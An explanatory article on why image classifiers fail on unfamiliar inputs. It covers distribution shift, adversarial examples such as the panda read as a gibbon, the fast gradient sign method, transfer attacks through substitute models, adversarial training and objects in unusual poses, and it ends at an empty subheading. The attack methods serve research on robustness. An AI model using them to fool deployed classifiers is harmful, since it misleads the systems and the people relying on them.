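# Out-of-distribution failures of image classifiers

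## How image classifiers learn and what "out of distribution" means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, car or school bus. Today's classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled photographs. The trained classifiers do well on new photographs of the same sort but can fail badly on other pictures, including many that a person would label easily. Researchers call an input out of distribution when the process that produced the training images would rarely or never produce it.

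Three cases recur in this literature, each involving a different kind of test image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a calculated pattern, too faint to notice, to an image of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) reported that a network classified a school bus in an unusual pose as a snowplow. Their evidence comes mostly from rendered images of computer models of familiar objects, which can be turned and moved at will. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) made composite scenes by pasting an elephant into a photograph of a living room. A network failed to detect the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in another.

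### From pixels to confidences

A digital photograph reaches the network as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 800 by 600 pixels has 1.44 million of these numbers. Many networks use a reduced copy of 224 by 224 pixels, which still has 150,528. Almost all of the numbers change when the camera moves a little, even if the photograph still shows the same cat. *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n, uses the term "semantic gap" for this difference between the numbers and what they depict.

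For each class, the simplest classifier computes a score by multiplying every number in the image by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. The lecture gives the example of a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. A different set of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9, so the classifier chooses "dog". A deep network stacks many layers of these weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, but it still produces one score per class.

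Scores can be negative or very large, which makes them awkward to read. The softmax formula turns them into confidences between 0 and 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

confidence in class i = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

In the lecture's three-class example the photograph shows a cat.

| Class | Score | e^score | Confidence |
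|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.13 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.87 |
| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

This classifier labels the cat a car, with a confidence of 0.87. The confidences always add up to 1, and the list has no entry for "none of these", so given a photograph of a piano, the classifier would also divide its confidence among cat, car and frog. The confidences depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −10, −15 and −16 give the first class a confidence of 0.99, exactly as 10, 5 and 4 would. Confidence therefore compares the listed classes with one another, without separately measuring whether the picture resembles any of them.

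### Training sets and test sets

The loss measures how wrong the network is during training. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. For the cat above, the loss is −ln(0.13), or 2.04, and it falls towards zero as the confidence in "cat" approaches 1. An untrained network gives all classes about the same confidence, so with ten classes the loss starts near ln(10), about 2.3. For each batch of images, the training procedure works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions.

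This procedure minimises the average loss over the training images, which statisticians call empirical risk, but the developer wants a low expected loss over all the images the classifier will ever be given, which they call risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that empirical risk has to stand in for risk because nobody has the whole population of images.

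The loss also doesn't specify which properties of a picture should matter. As Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, training gives no special status to a tail or a pair of ears and will exploit any pattern that predicts the label. If most photographs of cows show grass, using grass as a cue lowers the loss on cows. Grass is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training images but isn't part of what the label means.

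Most of this research uses ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. To check that a network has done more than memorise these images, researchers measure its accuracy on a test set, which contains images from the same collection that they kept out of training. Inception-v3, the Google network that Alcorn and colleagues examined, picks the correct label for 77.45% of ImageNet test images.

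That procedure is sound as long as the training images, the test images and the images in later use are all drawn independently from one source. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines this as the "no-shift" condition, under which low training loss should carry over to new images. But a test set from the same source also shares the training set's incidental patterns. The cows in the test images stand on grass too, so a network that relies on the grass still scores well. The textbook chapter gives the example of a company that trains a roadside detector on scenes from a game engine. The detector does well on further scenes from the engine but fails in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. The chapter gives no source for the story, which is best read as a parable. Whether or not it happened, no amount of testing on the engine's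 own images could have exposed the fault.

### Two senses of "out of distribution"

If X is an image and Y is its label, P(X) is the probability of each image, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the image. Their product is the joint distribution P(X,Y). Distribution shift means that P(X,Y) differs between training and later use.

The problem has no solution without some restriction on what can shift. In the textbook's example, the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect the swap from the pictures alone. Researchers therefore study restricted kinds of shift, and for images they mostly study two.

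Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be tested on cartoons of them. Cartoon cats are rare or absent in the training data, but "cat" is still the right label. The overturned bus and the blurred photograph are also examples of covariate shift. Each shows a familiar class in an unfamiliar form, so an error is simply a wrong label.

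Under semantic shift, new classes appear. Formally, the training labels and the new labels have no member in common, so P(Y) was zero in training for every new class. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. None of its labels is right, so the classifier should make no prediction. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses a driving system to distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. A bicycle is a semantic shift if it was never among the system's categories, while familiar categories at night are a covariate shift.

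When a familiar class appears in a new form, researchers can count how often the classifier labels it correctly. With an unknown class, they can only test whether the system notices that the image is unusual, which is the subject of a large literature on "out-of-distribution detection". Noticing that an image is unusual is no substitute for labeling it correctly. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects an image of an object in a strange pose, the object is still in the road, so, as Alcorn and colleagues observe, the car has to estimate at least something about it.

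Real collections tend to mix the two, since photographs of new classes usually differ in style as well. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduces a set of new-class images chosen to keep the difference in style small. Sources also use the terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which the textbook calls concept shift and illustrates with the names of soft drinks in different parts of the United States. In label shift, only the proportions of the classes change. For example, a training set may have 1,000 pictures of each class, although cars are far more common than fireboats in the world.

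### Unfamiliar to which model?

Whether P(X) has changed depends on the model's training data, which varies a good deal across this research. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so it applies the same pattern detector at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, at each layer, updates the numbers for each patch with a weighted mix of the numbers from the other patches. Both kinds of model can be trained on ImageNet or on a much larger dataset. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a score. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

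CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trained on images and their captions from the web. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes how it classifies images. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the label whose phrase has the numbers closest to the image's. On the usual similarity scale, a photograph of a cat scores only about 0.3 against a short phrase about a cat, just above the score of about 0.25 for pure noise. A multimodal chat model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series, feeds an image into a language model and answers questions about it in words, so it has no fixed list of labels unless the question supplies one. CLIP and the chat models are both vision-language models.

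Heavy blur and grain are new to a network trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, relies on this by adding blur, noise and similar defects to ImageNet pictures. But blurred and grainy pictures are common on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, an openly available web-scale collection of captioned images, for the defects in ImageNet-C and easily found matching examples. They also measured a statistical distance between the image features of the collections. ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION, while a new set of deliberately artificial distortions was about 70 units away. (The features came from a CLIP-trained network, so the measure depends on the same kind of model being studied.) When CLIP does better than an ImageNet network on blurred pictures, the score alone doesn't show whether CLIP generalises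 better or was simply trained on blurred pictures.

Even this comparison is hard to make for chat models. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, note that companies do not let outsiders inspect the training data of most leading vision-language models, and that the data covers an open-ended set of concepts anyway, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is ill-defined. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, add that these models train in several stages on different data. Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which is familiar from the first stage but not from the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. When the model gets such a request wrong, it has the knowledge it needs but fails to follow the instruction.

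Researchers have workarounds, but some risk being circular. Li and colleagues judge how unfamiliar a set of images is to web-trained models partly by how badly such models do on it. Lin and colleagues select images partly by how weakly several CLIP-like models connect an object in the picture with its name. Taken far enough, this approach would make "models fail on out-of-distribution images" true by definition. Both groups know this and bring other evidence, including direct comparisons with open training collections. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) defines "out of distribution" by how hard people find the images, without reference to the training data.

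### Why adversarial examples are a disputed member

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, using a search or a calculation, to make a model err. The panda is one, and a camera is unlikely to produce its exact pattern of tiny changes. Yang and colleagues list such inputs under covariate shift, Alcorn and colleagues count them as out of distribution, and Goodfellow and colleagues place them at points that do not have high probability under the data distribution.

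"Out of distribution" describes collections of images better than single images, because any one photograph, specified down to its exact pixel values, is extremely improbable. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, therefore ask whether an altered image still lies on the data manifold, the thin region of all possible pixel grids where genuine images are found. They think this is nearly impossible to determine for natural photographs, since lenses and file compression also introduce small distortions.

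One study used computer-generated drawings to test whether adversarial changes fool a network by moving images outside the region of real images. The network had to tell whether a curve crossed itself, and after training on 66 million drawings it was right 98.75% of the time. Pixel changes that were very hard to spot reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. When the search could only turn one genuine drawing into another, accuracy stayed at 94.8% even under the most effective attack, and the remaining errors tended to fall on curves that people also find ambiguous. In this experiment, leaving the region of real images accounted for most of the damage. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) provides similar evidence for handwritten characters, where ordinary adversarial changes lead almost straight out of the region. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar departure for CLIP-type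 models, measured in the model's internal representations rather than in pixels.

On the other side, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) describes attacks that stay approximately inside the region and succeed more often than those that leave it. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the changes are just noise from outside the data. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. The slight changes must therefore contain patterns that are associated with those classes in ordinary photographs.

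These findings conflict less than they seem to. An altered picture can be improbable as a whole, yet the network can misclassify it because of a pattern learned from ordinary images. The term "out of distribution" fairly describes such a picture but does little to explain the error.

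## A panda read as a gibbon after a computed change to the pixels

People who rely on an image classifier usually assume that two pictures nobody can tell apart will get the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested that assumption by searching for the smallest change to a picture that would break it. They took an image x, which a network labelled correctly, and picked a wrong label. They then looked for a change r, with one number for each pixel value, that made this sum as small as possible:

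c × (size of r) + loss on the image x + r, given the wrong label

The loss is the same quantity that training reduces, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixel values change. A low loss means high confidence in the wrong label. The constant c sets the penalty for a large change, and the researchers tried different values until they found a small change that still caused the misclassification.

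The search succeeded on every network and image tested. In one set of examples, AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich", although they look just like the originals. The change averaged about 0.0065 over 64 examples, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, computed changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Much larger random noise, with a typical size of 1, made the digits hard for people to read, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

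Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in tiny "pockets". An image would be extremely unlikely to fall in one by chance, but the pockets would be scattered so densely, like the rational numbers among the reals, that nearly every image would have one close by.

### The fast gradient sign method

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the long search with a single calculation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of numbers, one per pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Their fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each number:

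altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient)

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount, ε (epsilon), in whichever direction increases the loss on the correct label.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the panda photograph on GoogLeNet, a Google network trained on ImageNet, using an ε of 0.007. The network labelled the original photograph "panda" with a confidence of 0.577, and the pattern of signs alone "nematode" with a confidence of 0.082. It labelled the photograph plus 0.007 times the pattern "gibbon" with a confidence of 0.993. An ε of 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit picture file can record. Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for general readers, that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit picture in the published figure.

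The panda is one picture, so error rates over whole test sets are better evidence. CIFAR-10, the second collection in the table, contains small colour photographs in ten classes. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Test images | Model | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softmax classifier without hidden layers | 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.793 |
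| MNIST | maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 0.966 |

The MNIST changes are easy to see, since 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that each pixel of a digit records little more than ink or no ink, and people can read the altered digits easily. That is a fair defence, but it means the MNIST error rates are for changes that people can see and ignore, whereas people can't see the change to the panda.

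### Why many tiny changes add up to a large one

Suppose that a score is the sum of n pixel values, each multiplied by its own weight, and that an attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε. Moving one pixel value by ε changes the score by ε times the size of its weight. The score rises most if the attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight and lowers every one that has a negative weight, because all n contributions then push the same way. If m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, then:

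largest possible change in the score = ε × m × n

The visibility of the change depends mainly on ε, which stays the same for a picture of any size, while the change in the score grows with n.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values. If ε is 0.007, as it was for the panda, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, a value assumed here for illustration, the score can change by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Under the softmax formula, raising one class's score by 10.5 multiplies its confidence relative to any other class by e^10.5, or about 36,000. If there were two classes, each with a confidence of 0.5, the class whose score rose would then have a confidence of 0.99997.

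Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel value is equally likely to go up or down by 0.007, the average change in the score is zero. Its typical size is ε × m × √n, or 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, which is about 0.03. That would move a confidence of 0.5 to about 0.507. Pixel changes of the same size that are aligned with the weights have 388 times the effect.

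Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though more complicated than one weighted sum, behave like one over surprisingly long distances. When they added the computed pattern to a digit in growing amounts, the class scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. If the errors lay in isolated pockets, the results would have been more erratic. The same straight-line growth helps explain why networks give confident labels to images that mean nothing to people. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, whose response fades as an image moves away from a stored pattern. It still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its mean confidence in those errors was only 0.012. Averaging twelve maxout networks gave little protection, with an error rate of 91.1%, so the errors aren't quirks of a single training run.

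The formula does not include the training data. A CLIP model that takes 224 by 224 pixel images also receives 150,528 numbers, and the *GeoDetect* work described earlier deals with computed changes to the input of such models. Training on web-scale data may produce different weights, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect that more data alone will fix the problem.

The formula limits how far a score can move, but an error also depends on how far apart the scores were originally, and those scores are sums over n pixels too. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which every image is all black or all white, apart from slight noise. A linear classifier for this task can withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A weighted sum is fragile only if it relies on patterns that are faint in the picture, and the formula doesn't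 explain why training would produce such weights.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that such errors arise because faint patterns in ordinary photographs actually predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over images x is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it disagree with the label through a small change.

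Their mathematical model, in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, explains why a classifier would rely on such features. If the features vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. In an invented example, a classifier uses two features to tell cats from dogs. The visible one averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its weight is 1. The faint one averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so its weight is 0.01 ÷ 0.000025, or 400. A typical cat scores 1 from the visible feature and 4 from the faint one, which counts for more because it is more dependable. If an attacker lowers the faint feature by 0.02, the total score falls from 5 to −3 and the classifier answers "dog", although the visible feature hasn't changed.

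The main experimental evidence is the training set described in the previous section, in which slightly altered images carry the wrong labels that a network gave them. Ilyas and colleagues made two versions, one in which they drew each image's new class at random and one in which they followed a fixed rule, so that all the dogs, for example, were labeled cats. Visible shapes are misleading under the fixed rule, because a new network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would get every dog in the ordinary test set wrong. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered test images.

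| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, so even the network whose training images had misleading shapes did far better than chance.

### Objections and later work

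The online journal Distill published a set of responses to this paper in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the small changes might also contain weak traces of visible, robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images, so non-robust features can't account for all of the 63.3%. (Goh himself compares his figure with 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result.) With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that this version of the experiment is more convincing.

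Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when no pixels are altered. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and trained a new network on them with the first network's wrong predictions as labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace argues that the first network's mistakes contain information about how it classifies, and that the second network recovers some of it. On this view, the relabelling experiment indirectly copies a network.

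Nakkiran computed changes that fooled one network while ten other networks still gave the right answer. The changes worked 98.6% of the time on the target network but only 0.8% on a freshly trained one. Changes computed in the standard way had rates of 99.6% and 52.1%. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his images, the new network scored 2.5% on the ordinary test set, against 23.7% with standard changes. Nakkiran calls such errors "bugs", meaning faults of a particular classifier that involve no useful pattern in the data. He also trained a network on 10,000 of his black and white images, a tenth of them wrongly labelled. The network fitted the wrong labels almost perfectly, after which a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on nearly every test image.

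In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs exist and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that removing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also use Nakkiran's result to answer Wallace's objection. If mislabelled images that match a network's own answers were enough to copy it, Nakkiran's images should have worked as well as the standard ones, and they did not. This is a strong reply, and it leaves the modest version of the features account well supported: some computed changes exploit patterns that do predict labels.

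Those patterns may not be features of the objects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made training images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then tried four ways of learning from them. One used labels, and the other three learned without them, by matching different views of a picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They compared each method's accuracy with what it achieved on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Every method kept at least 79.1% of its normal accuracy with robust features, but with non-robust features one kept only 30.7%. Like the grass under the cow, the non-robust patterns seem to be shortcuts that help a classifier get the labels right in one collection but are of little other use.

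Recent work has mostly tried to separate the causes of adversarial examples or find a deeper one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and distinguishes altered images that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because the whole set of images that a network assigns to a class has far too many dimensions, and that removing them might require training networks in which this set has fewer.

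Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the fact that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of the units' outputs. The directions can't all be at right angles, so each feature slightly activates others. This rarely matters on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once so that their small effects on one target add up. The linear explanation describes the same kind of addition, but over pixels instead of features. In small artificial networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training the networks to resist attack reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard ImageNet network, Gorton and Lewis could measure overlap only indirectly and couldn't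 change it directly, so, as they acknowledge, their evidence that overlap causes errors in real classifiers is incomplete.

### Why the same change fools other networks

A change computed to fool one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. At their original size, the changes computed for one network made the other misclassify 5.9% of the test digits. When the changes were enlarged to a typical size of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

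The linear explanation holds that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. It also predicts that the networks will often agree on the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues computed changes for a maxout network and gave the altered digits to two simpler classifiers, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the corresponding figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linearity accounts for a large share, but not all, of the transfer.

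Ilyas and colleagues argue that the networks share faint patterns learned from similar data. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule relabelled set, which contained non-robust features from a ResNet-50. Changes computed for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set. Nakkiran's results fit this explanation, since his changes neither transfer nor give a new network anything useful to learn. The two explanations are compatible, because similar data would lead different networks to give weight to similar faint patterns.

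Goodfellow points out that transfer lets an attacker target a classifier they can't inspect. The attacker trains a substitute, computes changes for the substitute and tries them on the original.

### Training on altered images

One remedy is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original image and the loss on a version altered by the fast gradient sign method, recomputing the alterations as the network changed. The error rate on altered MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random changes of the same size left it at 86.2%. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network with a different stopping rule averaged 0.782%. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its mean confidence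 was still 81.4%.

These figures are for changes made in a single step. Projected gradient descent, a common stronger attack, takes many small steps and after each one brings the picture back to within ε of the original. In adversarial training with this attack, the network in effect learns to reduce its loss on the worst picture the search can find near each training image. A network that resists one attack may still fail against a better one. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training produced a fairly robust classifier when the training images contained only the features used by an adversarially trained network. The 2023 study of learning with and without labels found that such classifiers had only limited robustness under AutoAttack, a more reliable test.

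Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered MNIST images, but *Ignition Phase* (2025) describes a drop in such accuracy as a common effect of the method. Gorton and Lewis add that it needs a great deal of computing. The features account predicts some loss of accuracy, because the training stops the network from using patterns that help on ordinary images. The loss isn't inevitable in every task, since Ilyas and colleagues construct an artificial one in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though standard training finds an accurate but fragile one instead. On the superposition account, robustness reduces capacity, because a network whose features overlap less has room for fewer of them.

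### Altered objects in front of a camera

Some computed changes still fool a classifier when they are printed on paper or built into an object. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio studied whether this holds for altered images seen through a camera, and OpenAI reports that such images can still work when printed on ordinary paper. *No This Isn't About Knitting* (2017), a MetaFilter forum thread, shared the news that a Google classifier had labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a gun.

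### Effects on people

Goodfellow argued in his general article that human brains don't make the same mistakes, because if they did, the altered images would work on people as optical illusions. Later experiments found a mild version of this effect in people who saw pictures only briefly. Changes that fooled several computer vision models also influenced what these people reported seeing.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses a different kind of experiment, in which people looked at adversarial images and picked the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they picked the computer's actual label much more often than chance would predict. This suggests that some of the patterns mean something to people, but it is limited evidence of shared perception, because a person can guess a machine's mistake without being fooled by the image.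 The paper also raises the possibility that people miss other useful patterns because human eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns are spread too finely across the picture.

### Errors nearby and errors in use

A worst-case search can prove that an error exists within a stated distance of a given picture, and the success rates above show that errors lie close to almost every picture. Searches over an object's pose can likewise prove that errors exist. Neither kind of search measures how often a camera will produce such a picture. In the illustrative linear score, the fast gradient sign method produces a change of 10.5 in one step. If coin tosses chose the signs of changes of the same size, the chance of moving that score by even 1 would be less than one in 10^290. Szegedy and colleagues wrote at the end of their paper that they did not know how often such inputs appear, and Goodfellow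 considers them very unlikely to occur naturally.

The coin-toss figure isn't a failure rate for real use either, because changes in light or focus affect neighbouring pixels together. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones. It attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features, the faint patterns that an attacker exploits. If that is right, these patterns also cause some everyday mistakes, even though a camera would almost never produce a picture like the altered panda.

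## A school bus read as a snowplow and other objects in unusual poses

Unlike the altered panda, a bus lying on its side could easily appear in an ordinary photograph. Alcorn and colleagues looked for errors on scenes like this by changing the position and angle of whole objects, mostly in rendered images.

The snowplow example, however, is a real photograph of an overturned school bus that Alcorn's group found on the Internet. Inception-v3 labelled it "snowplow" with a confidence of 0.92. The table lists the network's labels for this bus and two other vehicles.

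| Object | Ordinary pose, rendered | Unusual poses, rendered | Unusual pose, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| school bus | school bus 1.0 | garbage truck 0.99, punching bag 1.0 | snowplow 0.92 |
| motor scooter | motor scooter 0.99 | parachute 1.0, bobsled 1.0 | parachute 0.54 |
| fire truck | fire truck 0.99 | school bus 0.98, fireboat 0.98 | bobsled 0.79 |

These are hand-picked examples, and the rest of the study tries to measure how common such errors are.

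### How the search worked

The researchers bought about 100 3D models of objects and kept the best 30, all of them objects that might appear near a road and that belong to an ImageNet class. Twenty are vehicles, and the others include a traffic light, a park bench, an umbrella and a German shepherd. A renderer, a program that calculates what a camera would see, drew each object in a given pose, and Inception-v3 labelled the image.

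Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three give its position (left or right, up or down, near or far), and the other three are angles of rotation. Yaw turns a bus as if it stood on a turntable, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side.

To check whether the errors came from the poses rather than the rendering, Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3 on 36 ordinary views of each object. It labelled 83.23% of them correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's own test photographs. They also paired 56 photographs with renders of the same kind of object in the same pose, and the network gave both pictures the same label in 71.43% of the pairs.

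For the main experiment they drew all six numbers at random, requiring only that the object's centre stay inside the picture. They made a million renders of each object in each of three lighting conditions, 90 million in all. The poses did not depend on the network's outputs, so the results give an average error rate over a range of poses.

The median object got the right label in only 3.09% of its poses. The figure was 0.29% for a jeep, 3.48% for the school bus and 49.88% for an umbrella. Accuracy was low in all three lighting conditions. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Typical confidence was 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for right ones, so the very confident errors in the table above are not representative.

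A separate search aimed at particular wrong labels. The renderer could not supply a gradient, so the researchers estimated one by finite differences, nudging each pose number up and down and comparing the results:

slope ≈ (loss at the higher value − loss at the lower value) ÷ (gap between the two values)

Each run took 100 steps, and each step changed the object's pose slightly to reduce the loss for a chosen wrong label. The targets were the 50 most frequent wrong labels for each object. This method reached its target in a median of 92% of runs, compared with 78% for a random search that concentrated on promising distances. With a different renderer, which could calculate approximate gradients directly, the figure was only 32% because those gradients were noisy.

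### Rotations of 8 to 10 degrees

Alcorn and colleagues tested how small a movement could cause an error by taking 100 correctly labelled poses of each object and changing one of the six numbers at a time. The smallest rotation that produced an error was typically 10.31 degrees for yaw, 8.02 for pitch and 9.17 for roll. A sideways shift of two pixels or a 5.4% change in the object's apparent size could also cause an error.

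The starting poses came from the random search, and many were probably already close to being misclassified, so this result doesn't mean that a bus becomes unrecognisable whenever it leans by 8 degrees. Later networks, at least, are much more reliable on objects near their upright position. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) turned objects by 10 degrees either way from upright, and five such networks scored between 91.1% and 100%.

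### What the 3% figure measures

The median of 3.09% depends heavily on which poses were sampled. The ordinary views in the check were 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera, whereas the random search let depth vary by 28 units. In the researchers' other renderer, which they set up to match the main one closely, distance ranged from 2 to 30 units. If the main search covered the same range, nearly four-fifths of its poses were farther away than any view in the check. An object at 30 units looks about a quarter as wide as it does at 8. The correct answers came disproportionately from close range, so some of the errors are failures to recognise small objects.

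Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on five balls, which look much the same from every side. The error rates were 4%, 4% and 5% for three soccer balls, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball. Many of the wrong labels for the last two were reasonable, such as "golf ball". The balls are a useful control, but an imperfect one, because a soccer ball's black and white pattern may be unusually easy to recognise.

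The scoring was also strict, since calling a beach wagon a minivan counted as an error, just as calling a bus a punching bag did. The four lowest scores were for the jeep, moving van, beach wagon and minivan, all of which resemble other ImageNet classes.

All the objects in the main experiment were shown against plain grey, the average colour of ImageNet photographs, to stop the network from guessing the object from its surroundings. This is sensible in a test of object recognition, but real buses usually appear on roads. The researchers report that errors were also easy to find against real backgrounds.

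The most serious gap is that the researchers didn't show the pictures to people. Many of the misclassified renders are recognisable, but a random sample will also contain distant specks and views of undersides. The researchers regard naming an object from an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task. Without a human score on the same pictures, we can't tell from the 3.09% how far the network fell short of what was possible.

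There is better evidence that poses cause errors in photographs. The team collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each object, and rendered the objects in the same poses. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders based on photographs that looked unlike ImageNet's. It correctly labeled about 45% of the renders based on ordinary-looking photographs, which suggests that something other than pose caused many of the errors on those photographs. For a sample of the odd renders, the team also searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class for the closest matches and found none that looked similar.

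### Other networks, and training on the odd poses

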